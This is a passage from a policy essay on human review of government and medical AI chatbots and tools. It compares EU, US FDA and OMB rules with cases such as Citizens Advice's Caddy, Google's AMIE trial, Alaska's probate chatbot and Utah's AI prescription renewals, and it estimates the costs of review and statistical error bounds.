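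The eligibility assessor is the hardest to classify. A ministry could argue that citizens use the tool, not the authority, and that no benefit depends on the result until an official decides. But Annex III lists evaluating eligibility separately from granting or withdrawing benefits, so a system can apparently qualify without doing either. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare for a later assessment. This exemption is not available if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their economic situation. An assessor that works from a person's income and household may well do that. (A simple calculator that follows rules written entirely by officials may not be AI under the Act at all.)

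The triage tool fits the wording of Annex III well. But that wording appears in an entry mainly about emergency calls and dispatch, so a provider might argue that it covers only tools used by hospitals and ambulance services.

Even if a tool is classed as high-risk, the law might not require anyone to check its answers before the user sees them. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the risk, and overseers who can disregard an output "in any particular situation", but it doesn't say that someone must read each output first. The law does require a human check for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions. There is no similar rule for benefits or triage. A ministry could perhaps comply by having trained staff monitor the service as a whole,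 and the patient at home would still be the first person to read the answer.

### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's health or access to government services. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal, though they can waive some requirements. It is unclear from the memorandum whose "actions" count. A retired woman who changes her Medicare plan because of America.gov's answer has taken an action with a material effect. But appeals make most sense where an agency has acted, so an agency could reasonably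 decide that a service that only provides information isn't high-impact. That position will be harder to defend if America.gov starts enrolling people in Medicare next year, as planned. OMB also shares responsibility for America.gov, so it has an interest in how its own test applies to the site.

### Software for readers who can check its reasoning

American medical-device law comes closer to the end user's problem. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the criteria, all of which the software must meet:

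1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling the professional what information the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which details about the patient are missing. The professional also needs time to review this information. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify for lenient treatment, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the doctor is unlikely to have that time. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason,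 since people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have to act urgently.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third criterion, even if it explains them clearly. According to the FDA, such functions "meet the definition of a device". They therefore come under FDA regulation, which can include review before the product goes on sale, although the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some lower-risk software. In effect, the exemption relies on a competent reader, and when there isn't one, the law regulates the software rather than requiring a doctor to sit with each patient.

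The FDA relaxed its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list still fails the third criterion. However, Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also describes how urgency moved from the third criterion to the fourth, but neither change helps software for patients.

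### General-purpose chatbots and intended use

Millions of people put medical questions to chatbots that the FDA has never reviewed. Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends on the use its maker intends. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's health records, and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the same month that software "simply providing information" could operate without FDA regulation, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. He named ChatGPT and Google as examples, according to Stieber's *FDA Says Many Fitness Wearables, AI Tools Exempt From Regulation* (2026), and said the agency would not shut a service down over one inaccurate result. America.gov's health answers presumably would have counted as providing information too.

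Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, both students, disagree in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). They point out that the FDA can infer intent from a product's design and how customers use it, regardless of its marketing. They argue that if OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough and doesn't stop them, diagnosis is one of the product's intended uses. This is plausible for a service built around medical records, but the argument is too broad, because it would also make diagnosis an intended use of a search engine, whose owner knows that people look up their coughs.

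Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that the terms of ChatGPT Health and a rival health service from Anthropic currently make the user responsible for evaluating health information. A specialised product for patients may therefore need FDA clearance while a general chatbot answers similar questions without it.

UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had obtained the first FDA clearance for medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Clinicians deploy its AI agents for particular care tasks. UpDoc obtained the clearance by keeping the language model out of the decision, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

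The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI in medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The independence scale separates information that directs someone to act from information that does not. The paper also suggests testing a product's competence somewhat as medicine tests doctors, first with benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation. It proposes no change in policy, and the FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

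### Carrying the test over to tax, benefits and law

A similar rule for public services might let a deployer give advisers a tool with few formalities, as long as the tool shows the rule and facts behind each answer and the advisers have time to check them. Before offering the same tool directly to the public, the deployer would have to show that the answers are good enough for people who can't judge them.

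The FDA's recommendation to point out missing information would suit the carer's case. An experienced adviser who saw the line "Earnings above the limit; pension payments not given" would ask about the carer's pension. The carer might also ask about it, because the line states which fact is missing. The recommendation could help lay users at least as much as doctors, and a deployer could adopt it without any new law.

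Licences make it easy to identify professionals in medicine, but benefits advice often comes from volunteers, and a volunteer with ten years' experience may know benefits rules better than a newly qualified solicitor. The rule would therefore have to test ability instead of titles. The FDA already suggests that developers may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the basis of a recommendation, and a deployer could run one with members of the public. In an invented example, the deployer shows 100 people a wrong filing deadline beside the official page, and 80 notice the error. It shows another 100 the answer that overlooked the pension, and five notice. A result like this would justify leaving deadlines to users and arranging another check for earnings.

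This kind of test would also be worth running on advisers. The fourth criterion covers whether software lets a professional review its reasoning, but Green's survey gives plenty of reason to doubt that people who can check will catch the errors.

It is also hard to decide which information the rule should cover, because it can't require official testing of every leaflet. The possible harm from a wrong answer, the FDA paper's other scale, seems a better guide than whether the answer is personalised, as in "You earn too much to claim." The New York chatbot's answer that an employer could take a cut of workers' tips would have been just as wrong if it had been given as a general statement. A wrong answer about entitlement to a benefit can cost someone thousands of pounds whether or not the chatbot knows her salary.

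### The case against a stricter rule

Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that lighter regulation saves young companies large costs and lets competition show which tools work. The cost argument also applies to governments, but the competition argument is weaker for official chatbots, because a user unhappy with the GOV.UK chatbot can't switch to another government's.

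Delay could be more serious. GOV.UK Chat became more accurate through repeated changes, and if a regulator had had to approve each one, the less accurate version might have stayed in use for longer. Benefit rules also change every year. The FDA seems aware of the problem of delay. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards.

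People with no adviser have the most to lose from a delay. Suppose 10,000 carers would ask a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and a new approval process postpones it by a year. If half of them would find the right answer elsewhere, 4,000 fewer carers get the right answer because of the delay. The Canadian auditors' test calls show that the alternative can be much less accurate than that, but in the Oxford trial people did at least as well without a chatbot. To know how much harm a delay does, a legislator has to measure what people do without the tool, which few governments have done.

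The advocacy group Free the People argues in *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* that because the FDA regulates products by their intended use, a company takes on legal risk when it directly improves its chatbot's health answers. The group overstates its case in claiming that AI consistently outperforms most doctors at diagnosis, but its concern about incentives is sound and also applies to the AI Act. If a ministry makes its benefits chatbot ask about pension payments, the chatbot starts to look like a tool for assessing eligibility, which is probably high-risk. The ministry's lawyers might therefore advise it to leave the question out. The chatbot would then be subject to fewer legal duties, but it would give the carer the answer that loses her the benefit.

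Legislators could avoid this by basing the duty to test on the subject a tool covers. Any official tool that answers questions about entitlement to benefits would need testing by people who know the rules, whether or not it asked about the user's circumstances. The ministry would then have no legal reason to leave the pension question out. The test need not be elaborate. Canada's AI Answers service had experts grade its answers to a large sample of real questions, though no law like the AI Act required it.

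## Trained advisers and clinicians who check answers before the public gets them

Testing a tool on sample questions shows how often it goes wrong, but it can't stop a particular wrong answer from reaching the carer who asked. A trained person who reads the answer first might catch the error. Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, has an AI tool called Caddy that drafts answers for staff to check before anything reaches the client. At a clinic in Boston, doctors watched live while patients talked to a Google medical chatbot. Both arrangements need trained staff, and a shortage of them is one reason governments offer chatbots.

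### How a question passes through Caddy

The Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the first version of Caddy and has since developed it with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government team that builds AI tools for public services. According to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), which reports a talk by Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice, Caddy runs on Claude, as GOV.UK Chat does. It writes its drafts from GOV.UK pages and AdviserNet, the charity's reference library. The two tools are therefore technically similar and differ mainly in who reads the output.

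Suppose the carer whose pension contributions bring her earnings under the benefit limit rings her local office before she applies. She speaks only to an adviser, who may be a trainee. The adviser types a question into Caddy, which drafts an answer with links to its sources. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can add edits or comments before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. In the original version, described in *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft if the supervisor approves it and only the supervisor's comments if not. The adviser then explains the answer to the carer in her own words.

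If the draft overlooks the carer's pension, a supervisor who knows the benefit can write to the adviser, "Ask what she pays into her pension." The adviser can then ask the carer, who has her payslip.

The supervisor sees the adviser's question but doesn't talk to the client. If the adviser asks only what the earnings limit is, the supervisor will approve a correct draft, and the pension may never come up. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that Caddy did worse on vague or incomplete questions. The supervisor therefore mainly checks accuracy, and whether the answer suits the client depends largely on what the adviser thought to ask her.

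The supervisor's role also serves a legal purpose. Organisations that give immigration advice in Britain need accreditation. Pearson said Caddy meets the requirements because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates each response, so the software itself doesn't give advice.

### What the Caddy trial measured

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, which compared advisers who had the tool with a control group who did not. The results came from over 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Stanford Justice Innovation describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, which appears to be the same exercise.

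Supervisors could pass 80% of Caddy's responses to advisers without revision, usually within about four minutes of the question. Answers had previously taken ten minutes. The average length of a call fell from eight minutes to four, according to a Sky News report reposted as Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025). Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

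The 80% is an approval rate, though Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as an accuracy figure. A supervisor might reject a correct draft because it is badly worded, or approve a wrong one because she doesn't know the rule. To measure accuracy, other experts would have to grade the answers independently, including the approved ones. The figure also can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because different people graded different questions, and advisers probably look up harder questions than the public asks.

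The gain in confidence is good only if the advice was right. The number of clients who claimed the correct benefit would be a more useful measure.

i.AI both helped to build the tool and announced the results. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the team states, "We only test tools we have built ourselves." Randomisation protects against some kinds of bias, but advisers who are pleased to have a new tool may report more confidence whatever its quality. There is a possible bias in the other direction too. The team has found people in its control groups borrowing colleagues' laptops to use a tool under test. If that happened with Caddy, the trial would have understated its benefits.

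### Wider use and possibly looser review

*Building better frontline services*, a page on i.AI's website, reports that over 40 local offices now use Caddy and more than 70 are on the waiting list. It also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers. The team hopes to reach all 250 offices.

The same page says Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed". An earlier official case study, *Caddy*, said that advisers and supervisors "always" reviewed and validated the content. The new wording may just be loose, or it may mean that supervisors no longer check every answer.

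Some Citizens Advice advisers didn't want to wait for a supervisor in low-risk cases, so the team began exploring whether experienced advisers could approve answers themselves. The team also wants to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that staff could use without review, and that might eventually support a chatbot for clients with basic legal questions. When an audience member asked Pearson whether the supervisor was unnecessary, he called the role a crucial safeguard but said the charity planned to automate answers that were consistently correct.

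Letting experienced advisers approve answers is a modest change, because someone who knows the rules still reads each one. A bank of approved answers for the public is a much bigger change, because nobody would ask about each person's circumstances. "You cannot claim if your earnings are above the limit" could be correct every time and still mislead a carer whose pension affects her claim. Someone would also have to withdraw each answer when the rule behind it changed.

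An experiment at Britain's Department for Education suggests who can use such drafts safely. For three months, a central team of policy experts tried an AI assistant for questions from regional officers, first on old queries and then for a fortnight on new ones. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by dxw, the digital agency that worked on the experiment, reports that such an assistant won't save time on simple questions that staff can already answer from memory. It also couldn't answer well when the answer depended on local circumstances, though it helped experts who knew those circumstances to find the relevant national guidance. dxw concluded that users need to be able to recognise inaccurate answers. The best user is therefore someone who would have to look up the details but knows enough to notice when they are wrong, and few people asking about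 a benefit for the first time know that much.

### Doctors who watched a chatbot live

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, put doctors between real patients and Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care clinic in Boston each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before seeing their own clinician. Staff from Google and the medical center ran the study together.

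AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms and history, summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. It then listed possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps to raise at the appointment. It presented all of this tentatively, with disclaimers.

Throughout the chat, one of seven specially trained doctors watched the patient's screen over a video call, out of the patient's sight. The doctor was to interrupt in any of four situations:

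- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

After each chat, the same doctor talked to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors. The patient's clinician, always a different person, received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

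The supervising doctors never stopped a conversation, but three times they spoke to the patient during or at the end of one. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and there was none. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for placing the patient's past surgery in the future. A patient could catch the wrong date for their own surgery without help, but would probably not know which further symptoms might mean an emergency.

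A hundred conversations are too few to show that stops are very rare. If three in every hundred conversations needed stopping, a study of this size would still have about a 5% chance of including none. The team also switched to a smaller, faster model halfway through, so each model had only about 50 conversations. The patients were relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

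The clinicians who saw the patients found AMIE's output useful and felt better prepared. Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians' without being told which were which. They rated the overall quality as similar, but the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and its first suggestion was right for 55. A clinician chose from AMIE's suggestions, whereas people in the Oxford trial had to choose from a chatbot's suggestions themselves and often failed to pick the right condition.

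Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible and safe enough to study further. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. Patients' attitudes to AI improved, but they answered the survey after a doctor had gone through the conversation with them, so the doctor may have caused some of the improvement. The study didn't test whether AMIE is safe on its own, and it used more of doctors' time than an ordinary appointment, because one doctor watched the chat and a clinician then saw the patient.

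### What should trigger a hand-off

A service can also let the chatbot answer most questions and pass the rest to a person. The result depends on what triggers the hand-off.

The simplest trigger for bringing in a human adviser is the user's request. Every service should probably offer this, because people who know they are stuck can otherwise be left without help. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* covers Citizens Advice's campaign for a "right to talk to a human" in essential services like banking and energy. Among people who had to deal with such services without access to a human adviser, 44% had delays in solving their problem and 14% gave up.

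But a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person. The carer who reads that she earns too much thinks her question has been answered. Relying on her to notice a problem before she is handed off has the same weakness as asking her to check the answer, since both depend on knowledge she doesn't have. A large "speak to an adviser" button would help confused or dissatisfied users much more than those who are confident in a wrong answer.

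The system can start a hand-off itself when its confidence is low. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers did, so these hand-offs could catch errors users would miss. They will still miss an answer that accurately repeats the wrong passage.

Sensitive topics are easier to define in advance. A deployer could send every question about homelessness, deportation or a child's safety to a person, regardless of the system's confidence. But people don't always begin with their real concern. Two people had to leave the Boston study during their chats because they wanted to discuss concerns other than the complaint on their record. One was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, both of which the study excluded. A filter applied only to the first message might have missed them.

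Signs of distress are a fourth possible trigger, and the Boston doctors had instructions to watch for them. But a chatbot can respond only to what people type, and the man halving his insulin until payday may type a calm question about prices.

For benefits, a deployer could have the system offer an adviser before someone leaves if their stated income is within £2,000 of a limit or the answer is that they don't qualify. Officials often find a wrong "yes" when they assess the claim, but someone wrongly told they don't qualify may never make one. This rule would have offered the carer an adviser even if she hadn't doubted the answer and the model hadn't flagged it as uncertain.

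Citizens Advice already has a public chatbot, Sparky, which answers general energy questions at any hour and passes "complex queries from vulnerable users" to a trained adviser (Citizens Advice, *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025*, 2025). The Greater Manchester group that built Caddy also runs Sparky, and had offered it to 15 other offices. This description comes from a nomination for an internal award, so it is naturally enthusiastic. It doesn't give the number of hand-offs or explain how Sparky decides that a user is vulnerable.

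A service that hands 3% of conversations to an adviser may be answering the other 97% well, or it may be failing to flag its wrong answers. To tell which, the deployer would need experts to read a sample of the conversations that weren't handed over and estimate how many contained a wrong answer. It would also need to know how many people reached an adviser and how long they waited.

### The cost of reading every answer

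GOV.UK Chat took more than 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks in the app, according to the Government Digital Service. If a trained person had spent two minutes reviewing each answer before the user saw it, the reviews would have taken about 500 hours, or 71 hours a week, which is roughly the working time of two full-time staff. This is surprisingly cheap for a national service, though covering nights and weekends would take at least five people, even if they were idle much of the time.

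Two minutes per answer may be too low an estimate. In two pilots at the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, advisers checked over 500 AI-drafted letters confirming advice they had given. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that more than 45% were ready to send and a further 47% needed edits taking less than two to three minutes. But those advisers knew what the letters should contain because they had given the advice. Someone reviewing a stranger's tax question might have to look up the rule. Supervisors didn't pass about one in five of Caddy's drafts unchanged. If the same share of answers took ten minutes each to check and the rest still took two, the total would rise from 500 hours to 900.

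Reviewing only some of the answers saves time but lets more errors through. The table assumes that 10% of the 15,000 answers are wrong, that each review takes two minutes, and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong answers they read, which is an invented figure.

| Answers reviewed | Staff hours | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 chosen at random | 100 | 240 | 1,260 |
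| 3,000 flagged as risky, containing 60% of the errors | 100 | 720 | 780 |
| All 15,000 | 500 | 1,200 | 300 |

With flagging, reviewers catch three times as many errors in the same 100 hours, provided the flags pick out the wrong answers. Most of the 780 errors that still get through are unflagged, such as fluent answers based on the wrong passage. Users are likely to miss many of these too.

Reviewing the other 12,000 answers takes another 400 hours and catches 480 more errors. At £30 an hour, that is £25 per error. This is worth paying to catch an error that would have cost a parent £2,000 in childcare support, but not one about the size of a passport photo. A deployer might therefore do better to choose answers for review by both how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost the user.

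### Whether reviewers become rubber stamps

A common objection is that staff will approve whatever the machine writes. *Humans in the Loop*, a research plan from LOTI, which works with London councils on technology, lists possible reasons: too little time, insufficient skill, performance targets, and being unable to see how the system reached its answer. Quoting Green, it warns of "a false sense of security" that leads councils to adopt riskier tools because they believe someone is checking.

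Good evidence supports the objection, including Green's survey and the Canadian reviewer who passed a call after assessing only one of its several answers. Clinicians in the Boston study completed 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they reported having had no chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This did less harm than it would have done elsewhere because the clinicians then examined the patients themselves, whereas a supervisor who skips reading benefits answers has no second chance to catch a mistake.

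Caddy's supervisors changed or rejected about a fifth of the drafts, so they evidently did not approve everything. But this was a trial of a new tool, and they may have read more carefully than they will after two years of mostly good drafts. The 80% pass rate also doesn't measure how many wrong answers they approved. Citizens Advice could find out by occasionally adding drafts with known errors to the supervisors' queue, counting how many they approve, and stopping those answers before they reach clients.

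Even a mediocre reviewer may catch far more errors than the user alone. In the earlier illustration of the residual error rate, users recognised half of the errors they read but caught only 15% of the wrong answers, because they didn't read every answer. A reviewer who is no better at recognising errors but reads every answer catches 50%. Employers can require this of staff but not of the public. Part of the gain disappears if the deployer tests less because it has reviewers, or if users stop checking because the answer has been "approved".

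### Whether review brings back the queue

The other main objection is that people use chatbots to avoid waiting, and review makes them wait again. GOV.UK Chat answers in about 11 seconds at any hour. Caddy's checked answers took about four minutes, and the client has to reach an adviser first.

Reaching a trained adviser can be hard. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a national poll, found that 31% of people who had sought free, independent advice had at least one problem where help was unavailable, had yet to arrive or took over a month. In a separate survey, 51% of the AdviceUK member organisations that responded had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. AdviceUK represents advice organisations and uses these figures to argue for more funding, but they are consistent with the reports of strain at Citizens Advice, where a shortage of experienced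 supervisors led to the creation of Caddy.

Caddy's results suggest that review doesn't have to lengthen the queue. Advisers already had to ask supervisors about difficult cases, and checking a draft is quicker than writing an answer from scratch. If the fall in call length from eight minutes to four holds up, the same staff could take up to twice as many calls. Adding a reviewer to GOV.UK Chat would add a new step, because no member of staff currently reads its answers before users do.

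But the chatbot is also supposed to replace telephone calls. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. Reviewing 50,000 answers for two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a day, or nearly 240 people working seven-hour days. If those calls would otherwise have lasted eight minutes, as at Citizens Advice before Caddy, staff would have spent about 6,670 hours on them. Reviewing every answer would then take a quarter of that time, so the chatbot would save three quarters of it instead of all of it.

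The saving would shrink if people asked the chatbot questions they would never have phoned about, as many surely do. The deployer could then hold back only the answers most likely to do harm. The carer could get the general rule at once, with a message that an adviser will check how it applies to her earnings and reply the next day. A day's wait matters little for most benefit claims, but someone with chest pain can't wait four minutes. If the wait grew to a month, many people would use an unchecked chatbot instead. AdviceUK found that 35% of British adults have already used tools such as ChatGPT for problems with money, benefits, housing or the law.

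## Expert review before the public relies on the system in Alaska and Utah

Having a trained person read every answer takes staff time for as long as the service runs. A deployer can instead have experts test the system before release or check its first few hundred cases, then supervise it less closely. Alaska's courts spent more than a year preparing a chatbot about inheritance. In Utah, doctors are checking an AI's prescription renewals, and the state may later let the AI send renewals to pharmacies before a doctor has reviewed them.

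### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the process in which a court authorises someone to distribute a dead person's estate. It is mainly for people without a lawyer. The court system built it with the legal technology company LawDroid, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts, according to Thomson Reuters. Like GOV.UK Chat, it uses retrieval-augmented generation. AVA draws only on the court's web pages, according to the FAQ in the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*.

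Mistakes in probate can be expensive and slow to appear. Suppose a man's mother dies and leaves savings, a car and a cabin. He asks AVA whether he can share out her things without opening a court case. AVA covers how to distribute personal property that way, but personal property legally excludes land and buildings. If he doesn't mention the cabin and AVA doesn't ask, he may divide the savings with his sister and learn a year later that he has no authority to sell the cabin. If his mother had debts, he may also have to ask his sister for the money back.

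Stacey Marz, the Alaska court system's administrative director, told NBC News, "We need to be 100% accurate, and that's really difficult with this technology" (reprinted in Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*). NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) says the project was planned as a quick leap forward in access to justice. Aubrie Souza, a consultant with the National Center for State Courts, said that the three-month project had taken well over a year and three months because of the "due diligence" it needed.

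The court released AVA in January 2026, according to the podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026), and the Alaska Court System was still offering it on its website in May. Despite that work, the court tells users that AVA may make mistakes and that they should check each answer against the linked pages. The FAQ gives no accuracy figure. The court keeps transcripts and may let outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report.

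Before release, probate experts can check whether AVA gives the correct rule, but not whether that rule applies to an estate they have never heard of. The court also tells users not to enter financial information, even though the estate's value often determines whether a family can avoid a court case. A good test would therefore include questions that leave out a decisive fact, as the son's did. An answer would pass only if it included a question about that fact or the condition under which it applies.

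### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend enforcement of such rules for a trial, and it did so for Doctronic, which offers an online AI health assistant. The published contract, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures dated October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more. The service started around the turn of the year at $4 per prescription renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

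Suppose a man has no refills left for amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. He opens an account, proves his identity and photographs the label on the bottle. The system compares the label with his record at Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks why he takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in his health. If the renewal seems appropriate, the system recommends another 30-, 60- or 90-day supply.

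The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. About 190 common drugs qualify, including contraceptives and treatments for high cholesterol and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion doesn't cover every drug that may call for laboratory tests. In the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring current laboratory results for some drugs still on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban, and removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

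The system must refer a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the case is complex or raises a safety concern. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees before dispensing the tablets that the renewal came from an AI.

Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it is sent. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ. Becker's reports 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much stronger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

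The pilot has moved slowly. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

### What the doctors found in the first five months

Utah published results from a small sample in May 2026. The AI would have recommended renewing the prescription for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They thought 69% of the referrals were justified and 31% were overly cautious.

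A second doctor then looked at the disputed renewals. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. But this procedure could only raise the figure, because the second doctor apparently didn't look at renewals that the first had approved. Sending the second doctor a mix of approved and disputed renewals would have shown how many of the approvals were also open to dispute.

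The doctors also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. According to the office's memorandum, kidney function is relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. If a man's kidneys have weakened since his last blood test and he has no symptoms, he will truthfully report no change. A doctor who reads his answers may well approve the renewal, which will then count as a success for the AI in the statistics.

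The doctors work for Doctronic, though Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

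### What 250 clean cases could prove

The first phase was not free of disagreements, but even a perfect one would have proved less than it seems to. A system that makes rare mistakes will sometimes get through 250 cases without making any. If each case has the same chance p of an error, and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

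(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. With 250 cases and no errors, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. An AI that gets 1.2% of cases wrong still has about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in a review of that size.

| Clean cases | Error rate still possible | Errors that would mean in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
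| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

No test of this kind could show that AVA meets Alaska's standard of 100% accuracy. Even after 100 perfect answers, its error rate could be as high as 3%. Utah's first two phases would cover 1,250 patients, which would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.24% if no case had an error. However, the last 1,000 of those patients could have their tablets before a doctor found a mistake.

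Even a single error raises the upper bound on the error rate. If doctors reviewed 250 recommendations and confirmed that 7 were wrong, the observed error rate would be 2.8% and the upper bound just over 5%.

The formula also works only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80% of errors and find none in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5% instead of 1.2%. If the AI never collected the information that would reveal an error, the reviewers may catch almost none.

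Cases also have to be independent. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If a patient forgets to mention a recent hospital stay, all three renewals may be wrong for the same reason. 250 renewals from 100 patients are therefore weaker evidence than 250 from 250 different patients.

An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for some drugs. If 250 patients each renewed one of about 190 drugs, there would be fewer than two patients per drug on average. Even if ten of them took a blood thinner and reviewers found no errors in those ten cases, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less exact for small numbers, gives 30%.) A mistake with a blood thinner can be far more serious than one with an allergy tablet, so a deployer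 should set the number of reviews for each drug or group of drugs according to the harm an error could do.

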